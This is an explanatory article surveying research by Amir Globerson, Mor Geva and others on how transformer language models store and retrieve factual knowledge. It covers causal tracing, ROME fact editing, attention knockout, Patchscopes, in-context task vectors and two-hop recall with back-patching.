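# Amir Globerson's research on how language models store and retrieve knowledge

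## What do Globerson and Geva's studies ask, and how do they look inside a model?

Amir Globerson is a machine learning researcher at Tel Aviv University and Google. Since 2023 he has worked with Mor Geva, also of Tel Aviv University, and various students and co-authors to study how language models store and use factual knowledge. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Gemini, is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Training sets its parameters, often billions of numbers, and these hold information such as the fact that Apple owns Beats Music. No programmer put that fact there, and nobody can find it by reading through the numbers. Globerson and Geva's studies belong to interpretability, a field that tries to work out what a model computes between receiving a question and answering it.

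Globerson came to this research from the mathematical side. According to Google Research's profile page, *Amir Globerson*, he earned a first degree in computer science and physics and a doctorate in computational neuroscience, both from the Hebrew University, then held fellowships in Toronto and at MIT. He joined the Hebrew University's faculty in 2008, moved to Tel Aviv in 2015 and has been a research scientist at Google since 2017. Most of his five paper awards come from conferences on machine learning and on reasoning under uncertainty, and Tel Aviv University's page, *Prof. Amir Globerson*, also lists a European Research Council grant in 2019. He still does theory, including recent work on how large a transformer, the design behind most current language models, must be to perform a task as simple as counting how often a word appears in a text.

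Geva took a degree in bioinformatics and worked in cybersecurity before she turned to language. She explains her reasons in *How AI language models 'think'*, an essay for the news site Ynet, where she compares the work to deciphering DNA and hopes for systems that people can inspect when they need to know why a decision was made. The papers are the source for Globerson's views on interpretability.

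Five of the studies make up the main line of work. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how a model gets from "Beats Music is owned by" to "Apple". *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) examines whether changing one fact in a model also changes the facts that follow from it. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) examines how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studies questions that need two facts in a row, such as who the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is. The latest, *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026), examines whether a model has one store for a fact or a separate one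 for each kind of question.

Globerson isn't the first author of any of the five studies, but his training shows, most clearly in the study of task vectors. In that study, Hendel and colleagues borrow the hypothesis class from learning theory, a family of functions h(x; θ) from which a learning algorithm selects one by choosing the parameters θ. They ask whether the examples in a prompt select a function in the same way.

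### From a prompt to a prediction

All five studies deal with transformers. A transformer first cuts a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here each word can count as one token, so the prompt has five positions. Rarer names are split into pieces, so "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The transformer then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The recall study uses two models, a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28. Both are small and old compared with the models of 2026.

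Each layer produces a new vector for each token position. These vectors are called hidden representations, and a 48-layer model processing five tokens produces 240 of them. The studies try to find out what these vectors contain and which of them the answer depends on.

One equation describes what a layer does:

xᵢˡ = xᵢˡ⁻¹ + aᵢˡ + mᵢˡ

The left side is the hidden representation at position i after layer l. It is the sum of the previous layer's representation, the output of the attention sublayer (a), and the output of the MLP sublayer (m, for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network inside the layer). Because each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, what an early layer contributes can remain in the final vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, call this running sum the residual stream. They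 point out that, because the final step is linear, one can split the score of a word like "Apple" into a separate contribution from each component.

The MLP sublayer works on one position at a time, so its only input at "Music" is the vector at "Music". An attention sublayer consists of several heads, which combine vectors from different positions. For the position "by", each head computes weights that sum to one over "Beats", "Music", "is", "owned" and "by" itself. The head linearly transforms those five vectors, takes their weighted average, and adds the result to the sum at "by". Because attention is the only part of the model that connects positions, anything specific to Beats Music that reaches "by" must have passed through attention at some layer.

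Attention in these models also runs only backwards, so "Music" can receive information from "Beats" but not the other way round. This makes "Music" the first position where the whole name is available, which is why the last token of the subject appears repeatedly in the experiments.

At the end, the model takes the last vector at "by" and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives a score for each of about 50,000 vocabulary entries. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. If "Apple" has the highest probability, the model has completed the fact triplet of subject, relation and attribute (Beats Music, owned by, Apple).

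### Where a fact sits, and how it gets out

Before 2023 the leading view put facts in the MLP sublayers. It rested partly on earlier work of Geva's, without Globerson. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, noticed that an MLP sublayer has the form of a lookup table:

MLP(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

K and V are parameter matrices and f is a simple non-linear function. Each row of K is a key, and its product with the input vector x measures how well the input matches that key. This number sets how much of the corresponding row of V, the value, goes into the output. In their illustration, a key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends with the word "a", and the matching value favours "while" as the next word.

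To see whether real keys behave like this, they sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and collected the 25 text fragments from the training data that most activated each one. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Keys in lower layers mostly matched surface features such as a shared last word, while those in upper layers matched topics such as television shows. The evidence for the values was weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top word matched the word that came after its key's top fragment only up to 3.5% of the time, though that is thousands of times better than chance. A pattern like "text about television" is also less specific than a fact about who owns what.

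Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, went after facts directly, with a method they call causal tracing. On the Beats Music prompt it would take three runs:

1. In the clean run the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves every hidden representation.
2. In the corrupted run the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Beats" and "Music" at the start, and the probability of "Apple" falls.
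3. The last run repeats the corrupted one, except that at one position and one layer the experimenter puts the clean vector back. If "Apple" recovers, that vector carried something the answer needed.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2. Restoring a single vector at the last subject token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only MLP outputs at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take a representation of the subject and output stored properties of it. Attention in higher layers then copies those properties to the end of the prompt.

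If so, it should be possible to rewrite a fact by changing one such MLP. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), does this. Suppose the aim is a model that answers "Sony". ROME first computes a key k for Beats Music, by running the name through the model after a series of short random texts and averaging the activity inside the chosen MLP at "Music". Next it searches for a value v: an output vector which, when it stands in for the MLP's own output at that position, makes the model predict "Sony". A penalty keeps v from changing how the model continues "Beats Music is a", so that the company does not turn into something else altogether. The last step changes W, the second matrix of the MLP, so that k now produces v:

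Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text, and Λ is proportional to v − Wk, the gap between the desired value and the value the old matrix gives. The formula is the exact solution to a constrained least-squares problem in which k must yield v and the other associations in W must change as little as possible. On a standard set of 10,000 edits, GPT-2 gave the requested answer 99.8% of the time after ROME, up from 22.2% before.

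That account covers where a fact is stored, but not how the model retrieves it. If it is correct, an MLP at "Music" writes in what the model has on Beats Music. The words "is owned by" come later, and attention only runs backwards, so nothing computed at "Music" can depend on them. The vector there may hold information about headphones, hip-hop and Apple all together. Some later computation has to combine the relation with the subject, pick out the owner and bring it to the last position. Geva and colleagues examined this process in the recall study. They were also motivated by Peter Hase and colleagues' finding that a fact can be successfully edited in layers other than those where tracing locates it.

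### Four tools

**Vocabulary projection** treats a hidden representation from the middle of the model as if it were the last one. For example, a researcher takes the vector at "Music" after layer 20, multiplies it by the matrix that normally produces the final scores, and applies softmax to see which words already rank highest. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the technique in a 2020 post called *interpreting GPT*, under the name "logit lens" (logits are the raw scores). Researchers can also apply it to the output of a single sublayer, to check whether a particular attention update raises the score of "Apple". The results are approximate, and less accurate in early layers, where the vectors may not yet be in a format suited to the final matrix.

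**Attention knockout** blocks one position from attending to another and measures how the model's prediction changes. The idea comes from genetics, where researchers disable a gene to learn what it does. Every attention head computes raw scores between positions and adds a mask to them before softmax turns them into weights. Normally the mask is zero for earlier positions and minus infinity for later ones, which stops the model from looking ahead. To block "by" from attending to "Music", the experimenter writes minus infinity into that cell of the mask for all heads. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, and e to the minus infinity is zero, so "Music" gets no weight and the other weights grow to make up the difference. The experimenter then compares the probability of "Apple" with its value in the untouched run.

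Blocking one layer is rarely enough, because the information may already have passed between the two positions at an earlier layer. In the recall study, Geva and colleagues therefore block a window of layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and move the window up through the layers. Knockout shows at which layers the prediction needs information to pass directly from one position to another. Causal tracing cannot show this, because it only tests where information is.

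**Activation patching** generalizes the third run of causal tracing. Researchers run the model on one prompt and save a hidden representation, then run it on a second prompt and replace the vector at some position and layer with the saved one. The rest of the computation proceeds as usual. For example, they could copy the vector at "Music" in "Beats Music is owned by" to the position of "Instagram" in "Instagram is owned by" and see whether the answer changes from Meta to Apple. This tests whether that vector, in that place, is enough to change what the model does. The choice of prompts largely determines what the experiment can show. Hendel and colleagues take the vector from a prompt with worked examples and insert it into one without any, to test whether the model then performs the same task. Elhelo and colleagues replace the subject's name with meaningless placeholder letters and test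 whether a few saved activations can restore the answer.

**Patchscopes** uses patching to get a description in words of what a vector contains. Geva developed it with a group at Google that did not include Globerson. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes four steps. First, researchers run the model on a source prompt, here "Beats Music is owned by", and save a vector, such as the one at "Music" after layer 10. Second, they transform the vector if necessary, for example if it will go into a different model whose vectors have another length. Third, they run a second prompt, written to draw the information out, such as "Tell me facts about X", up to a chosen layer. Fourth, they replace the vector at X with the saved one and let the model continue writing. This tests what a model can put into words from the vector without access to the original sentence.

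The output can be much richer than a ranking of single words. Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the method, layer by layer, to the last token of "Alexander the Great". The output described Great Britain at the early layers, then the Great Depression at later ones, and only after that the king. Vocabulary projection mostly fails in those early layers.

They also show that the older tools are special cases of patching. Vocabulary projection is a patch into the last layer with no transformation. Causal tracing is a patch whose second prompt is a noisy copy of the first, and methods that block part of the computation patch in zeros. Unless the patch goes into the final layer, the model keeps computing after it. So if the model mentions Apple in response to "Tell me facts about X", the name may have been in the vector at "Music", or the later layers may have supplied it after recognising Beats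 Music.

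## How does a model retrieve one fact, or apply one task?

In the recall study, Geva and colleagues break the retrieval of a fact into three steps. When GPT-2 processes "Beats Music is owned by", the early MLP sublayers first add information about the company to the hidden representation at "Music", much of it irrelevant to the prompt. Attention then carries information about the relation to the last token, "by". Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation information at "by" to extract "Apple" from the representation at "Music".

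The queries come from CounterFact, the dataset of factual statements that Meng and colleagues built for their editing work. The sample has 1,209 queries for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J, all of which the model answers correctly. The account therefore doesn't cover what happens when a model gets a fact wrong.

### The evidence for each step

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to show that information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject does. When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked at earlier layers. The order was the same when the relation came first in the sentence.

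By then, the subject's representation encodes many of the subject's attributes. At layer 40 of GPT-2, for example, vocabulary projection at the last token of "Iron Man" gives "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark" among the top words. To measure this across many subjects, the researchers collected Wikipedia paragraphs about each one, removed common words and word fragments, and treated the remaining words as likely attributes. The **attributes rate** is the share of a representation's 50 top-scoring tokens that appear in this list. At the last subject token, it climbs through the layers to nearly 50%, far above the rate at the other positions they checked. Very little of this information is there at the start, since the average of the subject's initial token vectors in GPT-2 has a rate of only 4.1%.

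To find out which sublayers add these words, they set either the MLP or the attention updates at the last subject token to zero for ten layers in a row. The attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 fell by about 88% without the early MLP updates and by less than 30% without the attention updates. Meng and colleagues had also pointed to MLPs at this token, but in the middle layers.

The attributes rate is a loose measure, though, because it counts words that go with a subject, and a word can appear in an article about Beats Music without being a fact about the company. So the 88% shows that early MLPs supply most of the subject-related content, but not that they supply the answer to a particular question.

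For the third step, the researchers took the update that each attention sublayer adds at the last token and projected it onto the vocabulary. If the top word matched the model's final prediction, they counted an extraction event. The **extraction rate** is the share of queries with at least one such event. In GPT-2 it was 68.2% for attention sublayers and 31.3% for MLP sublayers. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject lowered the attention sublayers' rate to 30.2%, and blocking its attention to the relation tokens lowered it to 31.5%, so extraction depends on both.

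The extraction rate also allows a more direct test of the first step. When they fed the attention sublayers subject representations saved from early layers, before most of the enrichment, the rate fell by up to half. Doing the same with the relation tokens had a weaker effect, which suggests those tokens need little processing.

The attention sublayers do more than copy the most prominent word. When they extract the answer, it ranks about 1,000th on average out of some 50,000 tokens in the projection of the subject's representation. This is far below the top 50 tokens used to compute the attributes rate.

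Some of the knowledge seems to sit in the heads themselves. For each head, the researchers computed a table of scores between all pairs of vocabulary tokens:

G = Eᵀ W E

E holds the token vectors and W combines the head's value and output matrices. The row for a given token approximates which words the head would promote if it attended to that token. In 30.2% of GPT-2's extraction events, and 39.3% of GPT-J's, some head had the answer among its top ten words for one of the subject's tokens. These mappings were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2, and the heads with the most mappings held hundreds each. In Meng and colleagues' account, attention only moved facts that MLPs had stored. The calculation is rough because it uses the initial token vectors, while a head in the running model receives enriched ones. It could therefore miss mappings or find some that the head doesn't use.

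Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the attributes rate could rise partly because vocabulary projection is imprecise in early layers. They doubt that this explains the whole rise, since the rate keeps rising in the last layers, where projection works best. They also note that a knockout doesn't stop information from passing at layers below the blocked window. A small drop after knockout is therefore weak evidence that a connection doesn't matter, though a large drop is good evidence that it does.

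### Does the account hold for other models?

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) call the three steps the "canonical picture" but note that later work has refined it. The account of the last step has changed most.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8b. They calculated how much each head adds to each word's score, and whether it took that contribution from the subject or from the relation. They found four mechanisms:

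- **Subject heads** attend to "Colosseum" and promote its attributes whatever the question is. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball".
- **Relation heads** attend to "country of" and promote many countries, with little regard to the subject.
- **Mixed heads** do both.
- **MLP sublayers** at the last token also promote many answers of the right type.

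"Italy" scores highest because both the subject heads and the relation heads promote it. In this account no single component needs to look up the right answer, whereas in the recall study the last token uses the relation to select it. The extraction rate can't distinguish between these accounts because it is measured on the summed output of all heads in a layer. A subject head and a relation head that each promote "Italy" would register as an extraction event even if neither could find the answer alone. However, Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten dataset and counted an answer as correct if it was in the model's top ten.

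Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested the first step more directly across model families in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, running causal tracing and sublayer knockout on 17 models. In most GPT models, early MLPs at the last subject token mattered most, as the recall study found. In Alibaba's Qwen models, early attention mattered more. Restoring its outputs recovered much of the lost answer, and setting them to zero sharply reduced the number of subject-related words.

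A third experiment, in which Choe and colleagues restored the subject's representation but kept one sublayer corrupted, gave a different result. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, corrupting the most influential attention layer removed only 8% of the recovery, compared with 84% for the most influential MLP layer. They argue that information can bypass a corrupted attention layer, and they trust the knockout test more. The difference between model families isn't consistent either, as LLaMA-3.2-3B also relied on early attention in the knockout test.

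The Qwen result may have another explanation. Early attention has to gather the pieces of a name at its last token before any MLP there can respond to the whole name. If Qwen models depend more on that step, removing early attention would remove the related words even if the MLPs store the facts. Choe and colleagues examined how models split names into tokens but did not determine the cause.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) examined enrichment in two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with 2,000 prompts each. On a prompt like "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they froze Merkel's representation at some layer and reused it at every later one. On average, the model could still give the correct answer (here, "German") if they froze the representation at layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA, or layer 8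 of 36 in Qwen, so the models do finish enriching the subject early.

They then looked for the layers needed for this process. They passed Merkel's representation through a few selected layers and filled the others with representations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. Producing the answer typically required several layers, but the model could skip at least one layer in between in 33% of the LLaMA cases and 79% of the Qwen cases. For most facts, they also found alternative sets of layers that worked.

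A result from Hochman and colleagues complicates this sequence of steps. When they supplied the finished Merkel representation only to the upper layers and left Gates in all the lower ones, LLaMA failed on 44.5% of prompts. Later tokens apparently draw on the subject's representation while it is still being enriched, although the Gates representations may also have biased the model towards answering "English". Most of the study's prompts also put the relation before the name, so the representation at "Merkel" can already reflect the question. That is impossible at "Music" in "Beats Music is owned by", where the relation comes after the name.

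The second step fits newer models well. Popovič and Färber trained simple classifiers to recognise the relation from what attention heads add just before the answer. With five relations to choose from and five training examples of each, the classifiers were right 91% of the time on LLaMA 3.1 8B. Accuracy fell to 65% when they could use only what the heads took from the last token of the subject, so much of the relation signal must come from other tokens.

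### Knockout beyond transformers

The recall study's knockout method has also been tried on Mamba models, which have no attention sublayers and instead update a running state as they go through the text. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) reports an early attempt, which blocked a token's influence on all later tokens. The flow of information looked similar to that in transformers, with some caveats.

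Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, made the intervention more precise. They rewrote each Mamba layer as a matrix whose entries give the influence of one position on another, so setting one entry to zero blocks one connection. They tested the models on 672 facts that all of them got right. Blocking the last token's access to the subject in the later-middle layers hurt every model's performance, including that of GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral.

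The pattern was different for the relation tokens. GPT-2 needed direct access to them in very early layers, while the Mamba models needed it in late layers. The 2024 experiment found that relation information flowed in Mamba's early-middle layers, but it also cut the links between the relation tokens and other tokens along the way, so both results can be right.

Endy and colleagues also found an effect they couldn't explain. In Mamba-1, blocking the last token's access to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. The intervention probably put the model into a state it never reaches on its own, rather than removing a connection that normally suppresses correct answers. Other interventions could do this too, in ways that are harder to notice.

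### From a stated relation to a task shown by examples

In all these prompts, words such as "is owned by" express the relation. A prompt can instead show the relation through examples. After "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model will usually answer "Yellow". This is called in-context learning, and it does not change the model's parameters.

There are two broad ways in which a model could do this. It could compare "corn" with each example and work out an answer from the closest ones, or it could first work out the rule and then apply it. Hendel and colleagues wrote the second possibility as an equation:

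T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

T is the transformer, S the set of examples and x the query. A turns the examples into a vector θ, the task vector, without using the query. Then f applies θ to the query without using the examples. In a normal run, attention gives every layer access to both, so the researchers had to force the separation:

1. They ran the examples with an unrelated dummy query, such as "Plum →", and saved the hidden representation at the last arrow after layer L. This vector can't depend on "Corn".
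2. They ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the representation at the arrow, after the same layer, with the saved one. The later layers now have the task vector and the query, but no examples.

They tested this with LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia models on 18 tasks, including translation, changing verb forms and naming a country's capital. The patched model kept around 80–90% of the accuracy it had with examples. Without examples or a task vector, accuracy was 10–20%. The best layer was at a similar middle depth in LLaMA models of different sizes.

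This shows that the vector can be enough for the model to apply the task without examples. A second experiment tested whether the vector also overrides examples of a different task. Given examples of "next letter" (a → b), LLaMA 7B normally got 92% right. When the researchers patched in the vector for "to uppercase", the model gave the uppercase letter 77% of the time.

Task vectors made from different examples of the same task lie close together. Projecting LLaMA 13B's French-to-English vector onto the vocabulary brings up "English", a word that wasn't in the prompt. But the study covered only simple tasks with one-token answers, and Hendel and colleagues said they couldn't explain how the model forms or uses the vector.

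### How task vectors form, and where one is too few

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic problems, such as inferring a linear function from examples. Task vectors appeared without any special encouragement, but they were often weak, and in deeper models the task information was spread over several layers. They also depended on the format of the prompt. When the prompt had a separator between input and output, like the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, Yang and colleagues found no task vector at all. They guess that a pretrained language model has already learned what an arrow means and summarises the task there, while for a model trained from scratch the separator is just an extra token.

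Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector works like a single example, blended from all the examples in the prompt. If the columns of X and Y hold the example inputs and outputs and β holds the weights of the blend, the blended example is (Xβ, Yβ). In a simplified transformer with linear attention, the model's estimate of the task is then the matrix

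W = Yβ(Xβ)ᵀ

This matrix, W, has rank one, so its output is always a multiple of the vector Yβ. This leads to a prediction about tasks that run in both directions, such as swapping a letter's case (a → A, but B → b), where the same matrix must satisfy both y = Wx and x = Wy. Since x and y are both multiples of Yβ, they are multiples of each other, and the two equations hold only if x = y or x = −y.

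The prediction held in Llama-7B. A task vector scored 91% on converting letters to uppercase and 99% on converting them to lowercase, but only 55% on swapping case, where ordinary prompting with examples scored 100%. The model mostly produced the right letter, but its case was close to random. Copying a letter (x = y) still worked at 98%. Antonyms, which Dong and colleagues treat as roughly x = −y, reached 73%, not far below the 83% with examples. The proof covers only the simplified transformer, but this pattern would be hard to predict without something like it. The case-swapping failure also limits the 2023 result, because swapping case is as simple as the original tasks and also has one-token answers.

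Longer outputs cause more trouble. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, compared task vectors with full prompts on current models. These are some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B, as percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Eight examples | Task vector only | No examples | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppercase | 100 | 88 | 0 | 100 |
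| Translation | 71 | 53 | 2 | 72 |
| Reverse a sequence | 48 | 6 | 0 | 52 |
| Remove duplicates | 38 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 80 | 41 | 38 | 76 |

The last column is their own method. It starts from an exact identity for the output u of any attention head when the prompt contains examples:

u = w·u′ + b

In this formula, u′ is what the head would output with no attention to the examples, w is the share of its attention that doesn't go to them, and b is their contribution to its output. Xiong and colleagues average w and b over a set of prompts and apply the averages at every layer and position of a prompt without examples. Because w multiplies u′, the effect changes with the input, whereas a task vector is the same for every query.

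Where the operator is applied also matters. When the researchers applied it in Qwen3-4B only at the fixed parts of the prompt format, uppercase stayed at 100%, but reversal fell from 39% to 8%. To reverse a sequence, the model evidently needs task information at the input words and at each word it writes, which a vector at one arrow can't provide.

### Is the relation in a factual query a task vector?

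The two lines of work describe similar processes. In recall, information about the relation reaches the last token, and later layers use it to get an attribute of the subject. In in-context learning, information about the task collects at the last token, and later layers use it to turn the query into an answer. Some tasks even involve the same fact, as with "France → Paris" and "The capital of France is". One interpretation is that the relation signal is a task vector that comes from words instead of examples, but neither 2023 study tests this.

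Later work gives it some support. In their review of earlier research, Popovič and Färber list Hendel and colleagues' task representation among the findings on factual recall, next to an experiment in which Wang and colleagues moved relation information from the last token of one prompt to another. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing it in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*. They built in-context tasks whose examples showed a relation from CounterFact. In Llama-3-8B, whose hidden representations have 4,096 dimensions, they disrupted the examples and then restored only a part of the representation with about 70 dimensions. This recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while restoring all the other dimensions recovered none. When they swapped in the same part from a prompt about a different relation, the answers shifted towards that relation.

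So a compact signal can specify a factual relation when examples define it. It is still unknown whether a relation stated in words, such as "is owned by", produces the same signal. One could test this by patching the task vector from a list of countries and capitals into the last token of "The currency of Japan is" and seeing whether the model answers "Tokyo". If Dong and colleagues are right, the two signals won't match perfectly, because the task vector would also carry a blend of the countries and capitals in its examples, and a relation stated in words has no examples.

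## How does a model combine two facts, and what can patching prove?

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from "Imagine" to John Lennon and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono, even though Lennon's name isn't in the prompt. Biran and colleagues study such two-hop queries, and in this one Lennon is the bridge entity. They started from the hypothesis that a model runs the same retrieval process twice, and tried to find out which layers each run uses.

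Their 82,020 queries come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and they tested four LLaMA and two Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. Some two-hop queries have shortcuts: a model might answer "Yoko Ono" because she is a famous performer's wife, or because her name often appears near the song's. So for each model the researchers dropped every query it still answered correctly without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"), which left roughly 70,000 to 74,000 queries per model.

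They then sampled two groups of a few hundred queries per model. In the successes, the model got both the two-hop query and its first hop right. In the failures, it completed each hop correctly on its own, such as "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is", but got the combined query wrong. Not knowing one of the facts therefore can't explain the failures.

The shortcut filters could have been stricter. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues exclude any query whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training data. That rule would exclude the "Imagine" query, since the song and Yoko Ono have certainly appeared together. Some of the successes may still rest on association.

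### Where the two answers appear

To look for Lennon inside the model, Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes. They took the hidden representation at "Imagine" and inserted it at the end of a prompt that gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. If the model then described John Lennon, they counted the bridge entity as decoded. They decoded the bridge entity in 41–78% of cases, depending on the model and the group. They decoded the answer, here Yoko Ono, from the last token, "is", in 71–86% of successes and 33–65% of failures.

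The count is generous because one mention of Lennon was enough, and they sampled three continuations for every pair of source and target layers, or about 3,000 per query in a 32-layer model. But failing to decode a name doesn't show that it is absent, so they treat their results as lower bounds.

The table gives the average layer at which each name first appeared in the successes.

| Model (number of layers) | Lennon at "Imagine" | Lennon at "is" | Ono at "is" |
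|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge entity appears at "Imagine" before the answer appears at "is". Biran and colleagues conclude that the early layers resolve the first hop, the middle layers pass the result to the last token, and the later layers resolve the second hop. They checked for this transfer with attention knockout, vocabulary projection and Patchscopes, and at least one of the three methods detected it in 71–97% of cases.

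In the last two columns, the answer appears at "is" before the bridge entity does for three of the four LLaMA models. This is unexpected if Lennon's name has to reach "is" before the model can look up his wife, but it doesn't refute the account, because the averages cover different sets of queries.

The findings also differ from those of the earlier study on single facts, where attention sublayers did most of the extraction. Here, MLP sublayers promoted the predicted word more often than attention sublayers did in all six models' successful cases (68.5% against 28.8% in LLaMA 2 13B, for example). The two studies used different models, so the second hop may not explain the difference.

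### Why a known fact might not help

Each layer has its own parameters, and a prompt passes through the layers once. Suppose the early layers store the fact that John Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono. They can retrieve it immediately for the prompt "The spouse of John Lennon is". In the two-hop query, the model is still resolving who performed "Imagine" in those layers, so they have already run by the time Lennon's name is available. *Hopping Too Late* takes its title from this explanation.

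The timing gives it only modest support. Lennon appears later in failures than in successes in four of the six models, but earlier in the other two, and the largest gap is three layers. Biran and colleagues therefore tested the explanation with an intervention, **back-patching**:

1. They ran the query and saved the hidden representation at one position after a later layer, such as layer 20.
2. They ran the same query again and put the saved vector at the same position after an earlier layer, such as layer 8.
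3. They let the model finish, so that layers 9 onwards processed a vector that had already been through 20 layers.

They did this separately at "Imagine" and at "is". Between 32% and 66% of the failed queries now gave the right answer.

### What the 66% measures

A query counts as corrected if back-patching gives the right answer for any pair of source and target layers. A model with L layers has L(L − 1)/2 such pairs, which is 496 for 32 layers and 3,160 for 80. The success rate is therefore what someone could achieve if they already knew the answers and could choose the best pair for each query. Biran and colleagues acknowledge this. They present back-patching as a method of analysis rather than a practical fix, and say that letting the model write out its reasoning would work far better.

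With so many attempts, some patches could produce the right answer by chance. If each of 496 patches had an independent 0.2% chance of doing so, 63% of queries would count as corrected. Real patches aren't independent, and a random disturbance would seldom produce a particular name. But "Yoko Ono" may already rank high in a failed run, so a small change could be enough to make it the answer. A matched control, such as inserting vectors from unrelated prompts at the same pairs of layers, would settle this, but neither the paper nor its appendix includes one. The 100% success rate on queries that were already correct doesn't rule out chance either, because a query counts as a success if patching at just one pair of layers leaves the answer unchanged.

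Some evidence suggests that the corrections aren't just luck. Testing more layer pairs didn't lead to more corrections. LLaMA 2 13B, with 780 pairs, had a correction rate of only 32–36%, while Pythia 6.9B, with 496, reached 56–66%. Successful pairs also cluster, and at the word "is" they tend to run from upper layers to lower ones, as the explanation predicts. *Auto-Patching* (2025), a follow-up that kept the source and target five layers apart, reports the best two-hop accuracy with source layers 10 to 12.

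Two later studies show how much results can depend on the choice of layer pair and the control. *Racing Thoughts* (2024) applied back-patching to ambiguous words in Google's Gemma-2. Choosing the best pair for each question improved performance by more than 30%, and no single pair improved it nearly as much. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) back-patched the image tokens of models that take both images and text. As a control, it did the same with equivalent text prompts to measure the benefit of extra computation alone. Back-patching image tokens usually improved performance more than the control did. But on factual recall it helped little in two models, and the control helped more for over half the layer pairs.

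### Other evidence for a late second hop

The best support comes from models whose training data the researchers controlled. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 two-hop questions. The questions used only 95% of the facts, so the model learned the other 5% only as separate facts.

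After long training, the model answered new questions perfectly when both facts came from the 95%. Accuracy also improved when a held-out fact came first, but it stayed near chance when a held-out fact came second, even though the model could recall that fact on its own.

Zhang and colleagues traced this to the layers above the fifth. For a single fact, the lower layers produce the answer, and the upper layers only convert it into output. A linear map could reproduce that conversion almost exactly. For a second hop, the upper layers must look up a fact, which they learn to do only for facts that appeared as second hops in training.

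They then made the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, so that each representation passed through the same layers twice. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was held out and to 84% when both were. The same design reached 79% and 66% on natural-language questions built from Wikidata. This is close to back-patching built into the model, but nobody picks the best pair of layers for each question, so selection can't explain the gain. The results support Biran and colleagues' diagnosis, at least in small models, and suggest that the upper layers lack the fact in a usable form because training never required it there.

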